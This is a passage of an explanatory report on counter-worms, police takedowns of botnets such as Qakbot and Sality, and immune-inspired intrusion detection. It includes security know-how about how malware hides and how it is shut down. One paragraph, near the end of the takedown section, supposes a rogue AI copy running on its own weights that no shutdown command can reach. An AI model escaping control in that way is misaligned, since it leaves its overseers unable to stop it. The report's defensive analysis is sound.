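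Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2026) developed the model further in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems* and reached a less hopeful result. To stop a botnet from forming at all, even a white worm that wakes at once has to spread faster than the hostile worm by a margin equal to its own self-deletion rate, because every deletion removes a copy that could have spread further. If an active copy reaches two devices on average before it deletes itself, their formula shows that the white worm can protect at most about 80% of the devices, because it dies out before it finds the rest.

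The two papers must define their spreading rates differently, because the 2023 rate would protect at most 18% of devices in the later formula. The later version divides the rates by the average number of connections per device, which may explain the difference. Oddly, owners who respond promptly reduce the white worm's coverage in that version, because a device that its owner has patched no longer passes the worm on. In both models, the white worm removes the hostile one only when it installs the update, not on contact. This makes it perform worse than the counter-worm in the simplest model, regardless of any deference it shows to owners.

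Both papers assume that the update makes a device permanently immune, but restarting a real device may remove both worms and leave it vulnerable, as happened with Hajime.

### Filters and patches instead of a worm

Networks can also use filters to block or slow a hostile worm instead of chasing it. Liljenstam and Nicol (2004), in *Comparing passive and active worm defenses*, found that filters that recognise the worm's content beat every counter-worm they considered, provided that enough networks installed them. When fewer networks had filters, or the filters only blocked particular addresses, a counter-worm that was released quickly and spread aggressively could do better. They also warned that counter-worms add traffic and increase the risk of failures.

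The same two researchers compared several kinds of active defence in *Models and Analysis of Active Worm Defense*. They proved that these could be strictly ranked by how well they fight a worm, and measured the total bandwidth used and the peak rate of probing while the worms fought. Because patching strangers' machines without their knowledge raises legal and ethical questions, they suggested that the immediate use for active defence was on networks that a single company or government agency owns. Weaver and Ellis would reply that the owner of such a network can use patch-management software instead.

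*On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches* (Vojnovic and Ganesh, 2005) analyses how fast such patching would have to be. In the system it describes, dedicated servers pass alerts and patches among themselves, and ordinary machines fetch the patches from the servers. The number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the worm's infection rate to the patching rate. On this analysis, even a worm that probes at random requires very fast patching, though Vojnovic and Ganesh thought automatic patching feasible if worms' probing rate were limited.

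Suppose that the worm doubles every hour, that clean machines fetch the patch at a steady average rate, and that the patch does not cure infected machines. As long as infections are rare, the final number of infected machines grows exponentially with the average wait for the patch, doubling for each extra hour. If 128 machines are infected when the patch goes out and the average wait is three hours, about 1,000 are infected in the end. That is a third of one percent of 300,000 vulnerable machines, compared with a peak of 84% for a single-copy counter-worm released at the same moment. With an average wait of ten hours, infections would not stay rare, so the doubling rule would not hold. The full equations give about 46,000 infected machines, or 15%. The comparison with the counter-worm assumes that every machine is already running an updater and that the patch exists, as it did for Blaster.

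Vojnovic's work set off a public dispute in 2008. Simonite (2008) reported in New Scientist that he and his colleagues wanted software updates to spread between computers as worms do. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft research revives 'friendly worm' ideas* (2008), the aim was to reduce network load by passing data from machine to machine instead of always sending it from a central server. A worm that probes at random wastes time on parts of the network with few machines left to reach. The proposed software would learn which parts were worth searching and move on after covering each one.

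In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier called patch worms "a stupid idea" that came back every few years. Other critics pointed out that a forced patch can break software that an organisation depends on. By 20 February, less than a week after the New Scientist story, Microsoft seemed to be retreating, according to Dark Reading's *microsoft moves to squash friendly worm* (2008). The company denied that it planned to build patch worms and said that customers would still decide when to install updates.

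Much of the anger was aimed at the news story, which described the research poorly. The paper was titled *Sampling Strategies for Epidemic-Style Information Dissemination*, and Vojnovic told Espiner, a ZDNet reporter, that he was studying how to distribute all types of data efficiently, not just for one scenario. WeLiveSecurity's *less worms than leeches* (2008), on the blog of the antivirus company ESET, likewise described the paper as far more abstract than the patch worm in New Scientist, with malware mentioned only to illustrate ways of distributing data. The dispute resembled the quarrel between Cohen and Bontchev, since copying from machine to machine need not involve breaking in.

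### The case against white worms

Weaver and Ellis wrote in December 2006 that people had been proposing to fight worms with worms about once a year. Much of their case against the idea is that anyone with legitimate access to a machine can use patch-management software, which is easier to test than a worm, while anyone else has to break in.

They then argue that breaking in won't work well anyway. A counter-worm normally relies on publicly known holes, and the hostile worm's author has probably closed them on the machines he has taken. He may also have patched holes the owner left open, since he has less reason than a careful administrator to worry about breaking other software. Displacing his worm therefore requires a hole he doesn't know about, a flaw in his worm, or an author who doesn't care. They admit that patch-management software can also fail on an infected machine, because hostile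 programs often disable it.

A counter-worm struggles to protect machines that are still clean because the hostile worm has a head start. One simulation assumed that both worms spread at the same speed, on the grounds that the hostile worm's author can copy any trick that makes a counter-worm faster. It modeled 300,000 vulnerable machines, with each copy of either worm sending 200 probes a second across the whole internet address space. The counter-worm started from a single machine once the hostile worm had infected a set share of the vulnerable machines. When that share was 0.1% or more, the counter-worm made a negligible difference. At 0.01%, or 30 machines, it protected less than 3% of the vulnerable machines in the median run. If both worms started at the same moment, the counter-worm could expect to save half.

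These results match the formula for a hostile worm that closes the hole. With r at 30, the counter-worm's expected share is 1/31, or 3.2%. The median is lower because a single copy depends heavily on luck at the start. Each worm's chance of taking the next machine is proportional to the number of copies it has at the time. Under this rule, the median share is 2.3%, and the luckiest one in twenty releases reach about 9.5% or more. If two worms start together from one copy each, every final split is equally likely, so 50% is only an average. At the simulation's probing speed, the number of infected machines doubles about every 50 seconds, so the defender has about four minutes between the first infection and the thirtieth.

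The models therefore support Weaver and Ellis's claim about the head start if the hostile worm keeps others out. If it doesn't, "effectively insurmountable" is too strong. A counter-worm that can evict the hostile worm eventually removes all of it, though with r at 30 a late start lets the hostile worm peak at 70%. The models can't show how often attackers close the hole, and for this Weaver and Ellis rely on what they call standard procedure and on anecdotes. Their other premise, that patch management is faster than a worm, agrees with the 2004 and 2005 models as long as the patch is ready and the software is installed nearly everywhere.

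The assumption of equal speed did not hold for Welchia, which searched much more aggressively than Blaster and clogged many networks as a result. Using Slammer as an example, Weaver and Ellis argue that a counter-worm copied from it and released at the same time would have been just as disruptive until it stopped spreading. One that slowed down to spare the network would have fallen behind Slammer.

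Two of their objections lie outside the race models. The first is that keeping r small requires the defender to react to very few infections, and a detector that sensitive can be fooled. The best detectors they knew of gave slightly more than one false alarm a day. If each alarm automatically released a counter-worm, the defender would regularly attack healthy machines when no worm was spreading.

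A counter-worm may also spread beyond where its author intended. The security researcher Dave Aitel proposed "nematodes", beneficial worms restricted by a map of the networks they may enter. But many organisations use the same private address ranges. A laptop carrying a nematode could move from one organisation to another where the addresses also appear to be permitted, and the nematode would spread through the second organisation's machines.

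### When both sides adapt

A hostile author who expects a counter-worm can easily improve his position. If his worm closes the hole it used, the infection becomes permanent instead of eventually being removed, whatever the head start. He can also launch from many machines at once, which raises r and can offset a larger launch by the defender. Finally, he can spread the worm slowly at first to avoid notice. The head-start ratio depends on how many machines the worm holds when the defender responds, so a worm that takes a month to reach 10,000 machines undetected is harder to catch than one that reaches 1,000 in ten minutes and triggers alarms.

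Each worm may also be able to break into machines that the other holds. If they do so equally well, the same number of machines changes hands in each direction, and the two terms cancel out of the equations. On average, the hostile worm again ends up with r ÷ (1 + r) of the machines, but machines keep changing hands indefinitely, and each change is another break-in on somebody's computer. If one worm is even slightly better at evicting the other, it eventually takes every machine, and a head start for the other only delays this. The outcome then depends on which side finds new security holes faster. If each worm can instead block the other completely, which Tanachaiwiwat and Helmy call an aggressive two-sided interaction, the hostile worm never disappears.

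Patches also stop working when attackers find new holes. *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) models viruses spreading over one network of machines while patches spread from neighbour to neighbour over another. An infected machine can become vulnerable again when its owner reinstalls the system, and a patched machine can become vulnerable again when a new virus appears that the patch does not stop. Depending on how often these events happen and on the shape of the two networks, the viruses die out, the patches die out, both die out, or both survive indefinitely. If both survive, defenders have to keep sending new patches for as long as attackers keep writing new viruses. Yang and colleagues accept Weaver and Ellis's condition that such patches should travel through software already installed on the machines, never through security holes.

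## Removing malware through its own command servers: Qakbot and later police operations

Yang and colleagues wanted patches to travel only through software already installed on the machines. On an infected computer, that software includes the malware, which will fetch and run whatever its operator sends. Police forces have exploited this since at least 2011 by taking over the channel that carries the operator's orders and using it to command the malware to stop. The best documented case is Qakbot, a botnet that the FBI and agencies in six European countries disrupted in August 2023.

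### The structure of Qakbot

Qakbot appeared around 2007 as a program for stealing banking details. By 2023 its administrators were selling access to infected computers to ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them. Qakbot spread mostly through emails with malicious attachments or links. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement supporting the removal warrant, published by the Justice Department (2023), records on an administrator's computer showed fees corresponding to about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

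The administrators gave orders from a central server, but infected machines never contacted it directly. Each machine had a list of 10 to 20 relays and tried them in turn every one to four minutes. The relays, called supernodes, were themselves victims' computers on which the administrators had installed an extra module. They forwarded encrypted messages to a layer of rented servers, which passed them to the central server. The supernodes changed often, which made them hard to block. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported 853 active supernodes in 63 countries in June 2023.

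### From the control panel to the uninstaller

The FBI first got into much of this system, including computers the administrators used, but has not publicly explained how. Don Alway, who ran the FBI's Los Angeles office, said investigators had reached an online panel the gang used to monitor and control the botnet, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The FBI also obtained the botnet's encryption keys, so it could send orders that infected machines would accept.

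According to the affidavit, the FBI would identify the current supernodes and contact each one using Qakbot's own commands and keys. It would have them replace their relay module with an FBI version containing a new key, which would lock the administrators out, and then send their traffic to an FBI server. The FBI would not have to find or attack the other infected machines, because they would make their usual call within a few minutes, reach the FBI server through the supernodes, and receive an instruction to download an uninstaller. The server would pass nothing on and would record only the machines' internet addresses and routing information.

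Researchers at the security company Secureworks saw the botnet begin to distribute the new file at 23:27 UTC on 25 August, according to *Law Enforcement Takes Down Qakbot* (2023). At about the same time, the gang's own servers stopped responding and others replaced some of them. The replacements needed a certificate to sign their messages, and the police had evidently obtained it.

*QakBot Takedown Payload Analysis* (Eckardt, 2023) describes the uninstaller as a library of about 11 KB that, despite its name, contained only the code needed to stop Qakbot. Running copies of Qakbot listened for messages on a private channel inside the computer, and the channel's name differed from machine to machine. The uninstaller worked out the name and sent Qakbot's own shutdown command over the channel.

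That was enough because of how Qakbot hid itself. When it started, it deleted its file from the disk and its entry in the list of programs that Windows launches at startup. It restored them only when it detected that the user was shutting the computer down. The command to shut down Qakbot skipped this step, so Windows had nothing to launch after a restart. The command probably skipped it because Qakbot's developers had meant it for updates, when a new copy shuts down the old one.

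Eckardt found two situations in which the uninstaller would fail. It crashed on some older Windows systems because they lacked a Microsoft component it needed. Versions of Qakbot from before November 2022 didn't understand the type of command that delivered the file, so the server kept sending it without effect. She considered both problems minor, since a surviving copy would find either no working server or one that the police controlled.

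The FBI also did not try to remove other malware. Qakbot's operators were in the business of giving other criminals access to infected computers, so many of the cleaned computers probably had ransomware or password stealers as well. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines and alerts their owners, warned in *Qakbot Botnet Disruption* (2023) that the computers might still belong to other botnets.

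### The warrant and the 2016 change to Rule 41

A federal judge in Los Angeles issued the warrant on 21 August. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2023) covered computers in the United States that were infected with Qakbot and in contact with its network. It gave the FBI 14 days to carry it out. Agents could copy encryption keys, server lists and the address information they needed to determine whether a machine was still under the gang's control. They could not copy other content or change how the computers worked, except as the affidavit provided. That exception allowed them to use the uninstaller. The warrant was a search warrant in form, but its main purpose was to stop a program.

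Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs search warrants in US federal courts. Until December 2016, a judge could, with few exceptions, authorize searches only in the judge's own district, one of 94. Under the amended rule, a judge in any district where activities related to a crime may have occurred can authorize remote searches outside that district if someone has used technical means to hide a computer's location. The judge can also do so in an investigation under the computer-damage part of the federal hacking statute, if the damaged machines are in five or more districts. The FBI relied on this second provision. The affidavit named ten districts, and the agent argued that the infected machines counted as damaged because Qakbot had impaired the integrity and availability of their data and programs.

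Senator Ron Wyden and others had tried to block the amendment in 2016 because it would let one judge approve the hacking of a vast number of computers. Techdirt's *FBI, Federal Judge Agree Fighting Botnets Means Allowing The FBI To Remotely* (2023) similarly complained that, in the Qakbot case, a five-page warrant with little about probable cause let the FBI search every computer it sent its software to. The page count is a weak argument because the warrant incorporated the affidavit, which gives the evidence over twelve pages. But about 200,000 American computers appeared to be infected at the time, and none of their owners had a chance to object.

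The FBI asked to delay notice until thirty days after the operation ended because the gang might otherwise find out and destroy evidence. Techdirt quoted an unnamed FBI source who said that victims would not be told at all. According to the affidavit, however, the FBI would record the machines' addresses so that victims could be notified. An internet address identifies a connection, which several computers may share, and only the internet provider knows whose it is. So the FBI passed its data to intermediaries, including Shadowserver and Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have stolen their passwords. Owners might have heard from a provider or found out from the website, but nobody seems to have published how many did.

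Two days after the removal warrant, an FBI agent applied for warrants requiring four hosting companies to hand over complete copies of the gang's Qakbot servers. The agent also asked the court to bar the companies, for up to a year, from telling their customers about the warrants (Justice Department, *Application for Warrant by Telephone Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2703*, 2023). These warrants did not require remote access because the companies could copy the servers themselves.

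### Numbers, and what the gang did next

The FBI identified more than 700,000 computers infected with Qakbot, over 200,000 of them in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Authorities also seized 52 servers and about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, and recovered more than 6.5 million stolen passwords and other credentials.

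According to the affidavit, the 700,000 computers had an active infection at some time between September 2022 and 15 June 2023. Many people mistook this figure for the number of machines cleaned. The gang's own database, which the FBI copied, covers a longer period, from July 2019 to August 2023, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). Many owners must have cleaned or replaced their infected computers before the FBI acted. Krebs on Security reported that the operation removed Qakbot from tens of thousands of machines, and no exact count seems to be public.

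At the press conference, the US attorney Martin Estrada said that the seizures would prevent Qakbot from coming back. Lyons, a reporter for The Register, later called this overly optimistic and wrote that the botnet had returned after three months. Its return was small at first. In December 2023, Microsoft reported a low-volume phishing campaign that carried a new version of Qakbot. In the first half of that year, Qakbot had accounted for nearly a third of the loaders (malware that brings in other malware) that the security company Reliaquest observed.

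In May 2025, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow whom they accuse of developing Qakbot and leading the group behind it. The Justice Department's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that after the takedown, his group stopped relying on a botnet and instead flooded companies' employees with spam, then tricked them into granting access to their systems, most recently in January 2025. Prosecutors also filed to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency that they had seized from him. The charges remain unproven. If they are accurate, the takedown destroyed the gang's main tool and cost it a lot of money, but did not stop it from attacking companies.

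### Other removals

Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details, was the first that US authorities took over in this way. In April 2011, the FBI seized its command servers and replaced them with servers that sent the malware a command to stop running. Rule 41 did not yet allow a single warrant for all the infected machines, so prosecutors brought a civil lawsuit and got a restraining order. The malware started again whenever a computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to stop it each time. To remove it for good, the FBI asked owners for written consent, and it eventually sent an uninstall command to about 19,000 computers belonging to some two dozen organizations. In the Qakbot operation, the FBI sought a court's permission instead of the owners' consent.

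Police have also differed over when to remove the malware. In January 2021 they took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that played much the same role as Qakbot, and sent out an update to uninstall it on 25 April. For almost three months the infected machines kept contacting police servers, so investigators could identify them and alert the owners, who then had a reason to look for other malware. The FBI stopped Qakbot at once, which protected victims sooner. But the Shadowserver Foundation pointed out that nobody could then find those victims by watching for calls to the botnet's servers. The foundation had to work from the gang's old database instead.

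The Exchange case of April 2021 involved web shells rather than a botnet. A web shell is a small script on a web server that runs commands for anyone who knows its address and password. Several groups of hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells on them. Most owners had removed the shells by then, but hundreds had not. The FBI used the hackers' passwords to make each remaining shell delete itself. It didn't patch the servers, so an attacker could have broken in again through the same hole.

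Of these cases, PlugX comes closest to software that nobody controls any more. One version of this Chinese spying tool spread on USB drives, and after its operators had apparently abandoned it, its copies kept spreading and contacting a single internet address. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address for about seven dollars. French investigators and the FBI then used it to send PlugX's own self-delete command, and by January 2025 the FBI had counted 4,258 cleaned computers and networks in the United States.

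The FBI has used similar warrants against Russian and Chinese state hackers who hijack home and office routers. In 2024 it used the Moobot malware to delete files that Russian military intelligence had put on routers, and it changed firewall rules to keep the hackers out. The Justice Department warned that resetting a router to its factory settings without choosing a new password would leave it open to reinfection. Restarting a device infected with Hajime exposed the same weakness.

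The Justice Department announced Operation Masquerade in April 2026. Hackers had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that victims who looked up certain websites could be sent to copies that captured their passwords. The FBI sent the routers commands to restore the settings and block the hackers' way in. It had tested the commands on the affected models with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and owners could undo the FBI's changes by resetting the router.

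The latest removal was of Gootloader, in November 2026. Its operators hid it in fake legal documents on hacked websites, and it had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reported the removal of the malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked sites. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) puts the number of websites cleaned in the whole international action at 681. A server can host many sites, so the two figures may overlap. The police mainly cleaned the servers and websites that spread Gootloader, and left the infected computers to their owners and internet providers.

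| Operation | Way in | Machines | Legal basis | Known side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood (2011) | Seized command servers, then ran substitutes | US check-ins fell from almost 800,000 a day to under 100,000 | Civil suit and restraining order, seizure warrants; owners' consent for full removal | None reported |
| Retadup (2019) | French police replaced a command server in France | Over 850,000 | French prosecutor's approval | None reported |
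| Emotet (2021) | Captured command servers sent an update | 1.6 million infected in the months before | Orders under each country's law | Other malware stayed; Emotet returned in November 2021 |
| Exchange web shells (2021) | The web shells' own passwords | Hundreds of US servers | Rule 41 warrant | Hole stayed open |
| Qakbot (2023) | Administrators' computers, then the relays | 700,000 identified; tens of thousands reportedly cleaned | Rule 41 warrant | Other malware stayed; failed on some old systems; victims harder to find |
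| Moobot (2024) | The malware on the routers | Hundreds of routers or more | US warrant | A factory reset could reopen the router |
| PlugX (2025) | Abandoned command address | 4,258 in the US | Nine US warrants, French investigation | None reported; infected USB drives remained |
| Masquerade (2026) | Commands sent to hijacked routers | Routers in more than 23 US states | US court authorization | None reported |
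| Sality (2026) | False entries in the machines' contact lists | Over 15,000 cut off | Domain seizures; a private company did the rest in partnership with police | Malware stays on the machines |
| Gootloader (2026) | Remote operation on hacked web servers | Over 100 servers | US warrants | None reported |

The last column may understate the harm. Most of the reports come from the agencies that ran the operations or companies that helped them, and an owner who didn't know about an operation would have had no reason to connect a crash with it. Qakbot is an exception, since independent analysts examined the file and found only harmless faults. Still, a failure on the scale of Welchia's would have been hard to hide, and there is no sign of one.

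### Why the removers did not need to copy themselves

A counter-worm has to search for machines, and how many it protects depends on how far behind it starts. With Qakbot the head-start ratio hardly mattered, because the infected machines contacted the FBI's servers themselves. The FBI could therefore reach a very large number of machines with a handful of servers. Every infected computer that was switched on and online would make contact within minutes of the FBI taking control of the supernodes, and the 14-day warrant gave the others time to come back online. The operation needed no scanning, so it produced none of the traffic with which Welchia clogged networks.

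The FBI could also leave clean machines alone, whereas a counter-worm that protects clean machines has to break into them too. According to the affidavit, only computers infected with Qakbot had the keys to communicate with its servers, so any computer that connected successfully was infected.

The malware also had built-in commands for updating, shutting down or deleting itself, and the police only had to send them. This kept their own code short, which made it easier to test. The FBI tested its Qakbot files and reviewed their source code before asking for the warrant. Where possible, it seems safer to send a command that the malware already accepts than to write a program that hunts for its files. The French police and the security company Avast used the same approach against Retadup. A specially prepared reply from the server made the malware destroy itself without any new program running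 on the victims' machines.

Finally, identifiable officials were accountable for the Qakbot operation. An FBI agent swore to the plan, a judge could have refused it, and the authorities later published the documents. Owners who suffered damage would know whom to blame, unlike the universities and companies that Welchia hit. This protection is weaker in practice, because an owner who never receives notice can't complain. Action on machines in other countries raises separate legal questions, since a US warrant doesn't authorize searches abroad.

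Private companies have begun to play a larger part. Avast and Sekoia helped police find a way to gain access, and in 2026 the security company CrowdStrike carried out the technical side of two disruptions itself, working with Google and Shadowserver on the one against the Glassworm botnet.

### When there is no command server to capture

These operations work only if the police can take over the malware's command channel. With Qakbot, they needed the gang's keys as well as its servers. An operator who keeps his signing key safe can prevent anyone else from sending commands to the malware, even someone who controls the network.

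Sality had both defenses. The botnet had infected more than 11 million devices since 2003, according to CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*. Like Hajime, it was a peer-to-peer network, so police had no central server to seize. Infected machines also checked the digital signature on every program they received and ran only those from the operator. Police had been working on Sality since 2017.

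*Peer Pressure* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a weakness the company found in how the infected machines kept in touch. Each one had a list of reachable infected machines, checked every 40 minutes that they still answered, and removed those that didn't. The lists had no protection, and any computer that used Sality's protocol could join the network. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike began making the machines replace the genuine entries with its own servers. It couldn't reach machines behind firewalls directly, so it had to wait for them to make contact. Meanwhile, the authorities acted against the web addresses from which Sality downloaded other malware. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced domain seizures in the United States and action against other domains in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania.

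More than 15,000 machines lost contact with the operator, but Sality is still on them. CrowdStrike could not send an uninstaller, since the machines would have rejected a program without the operator's signature, so it told owners to remove the malware themselves. Unlike Qakbot's victims, these owners have malware that can keep spreading without orders, because Sality attaches itself to program files that people then share. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* reports that the operator is still at large and may try to rebuild. CrowdStrike argues that he can't simply release an improved version, because it would have to compete with the old one for the same files.

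The FBI had more success in 2023 with Snake, a Russian spying tool whose infected computers also formed a peer-to-peer network. Forry's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* attributed Snake to officers of Center 16, a unit of Russia's security service. The FBI learned enough of Snake's private protocol to send commands that made it overwrite its own essential parts. Defenders can therefore make a botnet without a central server destroy itself if they learn how to send it the right commands.

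Glassworm targeted software developers and had four command channels. TechRadar lists them as a cryptocurrency blockchain, a file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events and ordinary rented servers. If defenders had cut only one, the operators could have used another to rebuild. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the company, with Google and Shadowserver, disrupted all four at once on 26 May 2026. The operators lost contact with the infected machines, but this achieved less than cleaning the machines would have.

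Blaster had no command channel, so the police could not have captured anything that would make it stop. The owners, Microsoft and the internet providers had to deal with it instead. Abandoned software can sometimes still be reached, as PlugX was, because it kept accepting commands from an address that its operators no longer used. A rogue AI copy might resemble either one. If it still calls a server that somebody can take over, and acts on the replies, a remover might work as it did against PlugX. If it runs on its own weights and has no reason to obey anyone, there is no shutdown command to send, and a defender has to get into each machine by other means.

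## How a program tells hostile code from legitimate code

Only computers infected with Qakbot held the keys to communicate with its servers, so the FBI did not have to work out which ones were infected. Most defenders have to judge each program they come across, usually by comparing it with malware that analysts have already studied. An analyst takes a virus apart and picks a signature, a run of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes that appears in every copy and, with luck, in no legitimate program. A scanner then searches files for that signature. Scanners raise few false alarms, but they miss anything new. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, Kephart counted about 2,000 DOS viruses around 1994, with two or three new ones a day, and thought that analysts were already swamped.

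The other method is to learn what is normal on a machine and treat everything else as suspect. In the 1990s, several groups built security programs of this kind, called artificial immune systems, which were modelled on the way the body tells its own cells from foreign ones. Essays on AI policy now use "immune system" more loosely, for almost any automated defence.

### Negative selection

T cells, a type of white blood cell, carry receptors that the body builds largely at random, so some receptors fit the body's own proteins. New T cells spend time in an organ called the thymus, where those that react to the proteins there die. The survivors should react only to something foreign.

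*Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) describes a way to detect changes to files. The program cuts the protected file into short strings of equal length. It then generates random strings of the same length, discards any that match a piece of the file, and keeps the rest as detectors. It regularly compares these detectors with the file. Because no detector matched the original, any match means that the file has changed.

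Two strings match if they agree at a set number of neighbouring positions, so one detector can cover many possible changes. For example, a sixteen-bit file might be cut into 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, with two neighbouring positions enough for a match. The candidate detector 1000 is rejected because its last three positions agree with those of 0000. The candidate 1101 matches none of the four pieces, so it becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0011 to 0101, the detector matches the new string and the program reports the change. But if the virus changes 0011 to 0010, no detector can catch it, because every string that matches 0010 also matches one of the original pieces. Researchers call such a string a hole.

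The method's cost depends on how many random candidates the program has to try. Suppose that a detector matches a random string with probability m, and that the normal data consist of N patterns. A candidate survives comparison with all of them with probability (1 − m)^N. A set of k detectors misses a random foreign string with probability (1 − m)^k, which is close to e^(−mk) when m is small. For a chosen miss rate, the defender therefore needs −ln(miss rate) ÷ m detectors. Dividing by the survival probability gives the number of candidates:

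−ln(miss rate) ÷ (m × (1 − m)^N)

If a detector has a 1% chance of matching a random pattern and a 10% miss rate is acceptable, about 230 detectors are enough, however many normal patterns there are. Finding them takes about 35,000 candidates for 500 normal patterns and about 5.3 million for 1,000, since every extra 500 patterns multiplies the number of candidates by about 150.

Some of this work comes from a poor choice of m. Forrest and colleagues showed that the number of candidates is lowest when m is about 1/N. For 1,000 patterns, this choice reduces the number of candidates to about 6,300, but the defender then needs about 2,300 detectors, ten times as many as before, and has to compare all of them with the data at every check.

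In a test on random data, the program tried nearly 35,000 candidates to find 46 detectors to protect 128 strings. These detectors caught a change to a single string 84% of the time, compared with a predicted 91%. Real viruses were easier to catch because they alter many strings at once. Ten detectors caught the Timid virus, which added 300 bytes to a DOS program, in all 100 trials. The hardest case was a change to a single instruction, which 100 detectors missed 24% of the time. However, each computer can make its own random detectors, and if five computers with independent sets checked for the same change, all five would miss it less than once in a thousand trials.

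The method also has limits that adding detectors doesn't remove. The file must be clean when the program makes the detectors and must not change afterward. The detectors miss deletions, and they would also miss a virus assembled from pieces of the file itself, although Forrest and colleagues thought such a virus would be very hard to write.

By 1996, members of the same group had found ways to construct detectors directly from the normal patterns, in time roughly proportional to the number of patterns. The computation no longer grew exponentially with N, but it still rises steeply with the number of positions that must agree. Later researchers showed that a program can decide whether any valid detector would match a string without listing the detectors. These methods do not fill the holes. In *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System*, Hofmeyr and Forrest had each computer scramble the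 bits differently before comparing them, so that a string in a hole on one computer might be detectable on another.

### From files to behaviour

Owners install updates, edit files and add programs, so a defender needs a more stable baseline than the files themselves. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) looked at what programs do when they run. A program must ask the operating system to open a file or start another program, and each such request is a system call. The full sequence of calls differs from run to run, but short stretches of it recur.

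"A Sense of Self for Unix Processes" (1996) tests whether a program's system calls can reveal an attack, using sendmail, the mail program on most Unix computers of the time. The researchers sent 112 test messages that varied in length, content and destination, and recorded which calls followed which within a few positions. Over 1.5 million calls produced a list of only about 1,500 normal pairs. The researchers then ran attacks and measured the mismatch rate, the percentage of pairs that were not on the list. Successful attacks on sendmail gave rates between 0.3% and 5.3%, depending on the attack and on how far ahead the comparison looked. Other programs, compared with sendmail's list, gave about 5% to 32%.

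However, a harmless error in which two addresses forwarded mail to each other in a loop produced a mismatch rate of 1.8%, well above the 0.3% of the least visible attack, so no single threshold would have separated errors from attacks. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate, because the team kept adding new pairs from its normal messages until none were left. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, also traced programs while people were using them. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password, since every program then behaves as usual.

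Hofmeyr and Forrest applied negative selection to a network of 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. Their system, LISYS, described each connection in 49 bits that encoded the two computers involved and the service they used. Fifty days of traffic contained 3,900 different normal patterns. Each computer had 100 random detectors, which matched a connection if 12 neighbouring bits agreed. A new detector was trained for four days and deleted if it matched anything in that time. After that, it raised an alarm if it made ten matches within a fairly short time. An operator had a day to confirm the alarm; otherwise the detector was deleted and replaced with a new one.

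In simulations with these settings, LISYS caught all seven recorded real incidents and raised 1.76 false alarms a day, or about one per 14,000 connections. Cutting the training period to half a day raised the rate to 15 a day. Operator confirmation reduced false alarms by a factor of three. But the simulated normal traffic was drawn at random from patterns already recorded, so it included no new kinds of legitimate connection. A live network would probably have produced more false alarms. Balthrop, Forrest and Glickman later tested a simplified version on more controlled data in *Revisiting LISYS* to find which settings most affected false alarms.

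Hofmeyr and Forrest had also left out traffic to web and file servers, because strangers contact these servers all the time and the traffic has no stable pattern. LISYS would therefore have missed break-ins through a web server, the route the AI agents used to reach their targets in Air and colleagues' tests.

### Slowing a suspect down

LISYS and the sendmail experiment only reported what they found. Some commercial products of the time could kill a program or cut off a network automatically, but few administrators could risk using these features because the product might be wrong. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, tried a milder response. Their Linux extension, pH, learned the normal system calls of every program and slowed any program that departed from them. The delay doubled with each abnormal call among the program's last 128. With the setting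 they used, four abnormal calls delayed each further call by 0.64 seconds, and ten would have delayed it by about 41 seconds. If a program behaved abnormally enough, pH could also stop it from starting other programs.

The tests used three attacks. In the first, an intruder got in through a hidden password in the remote login program, and delays slowed his connection but didn't keep him out. Delays also failed to stop the second attack, which fed the same program too much data. Blocking the start of new programs stopped both. Blocking didn't work against the third attack, which misused sendmail, but the delays grew to at least two hours. Neither response was enough for all three attacks.

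The researchers also ran pH on their own computers. It quickly settled on a normal profile for small programs such as a clock and a battery display, then slowed them down when the user moved a window. Delaying the program that draws the screen was more serious because it could freeze the user's whole session. The Netscape browser and other large programs varied so much that pH usually never settled on a normal profile for them and left them alone. Still, delaying suspicious programs suits an uncertain detector, since a false alarm normally causes the owner a short wait while a real attack is delayed repeatedly.

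### IBM's immune system and the kill signal

Kephart, who worked at IBM, thought that telling self from non-self was the wrong goal for computers. A body can safely reject anything unfamiliar because its chemistry hardly changes over a lifetime and it rarely loses anything useful by doing so, but computer owners install new software and expect it to run. He warned that a false alarm could do more harm than the virus, because a frightened user might erase a good program or stop using protection.

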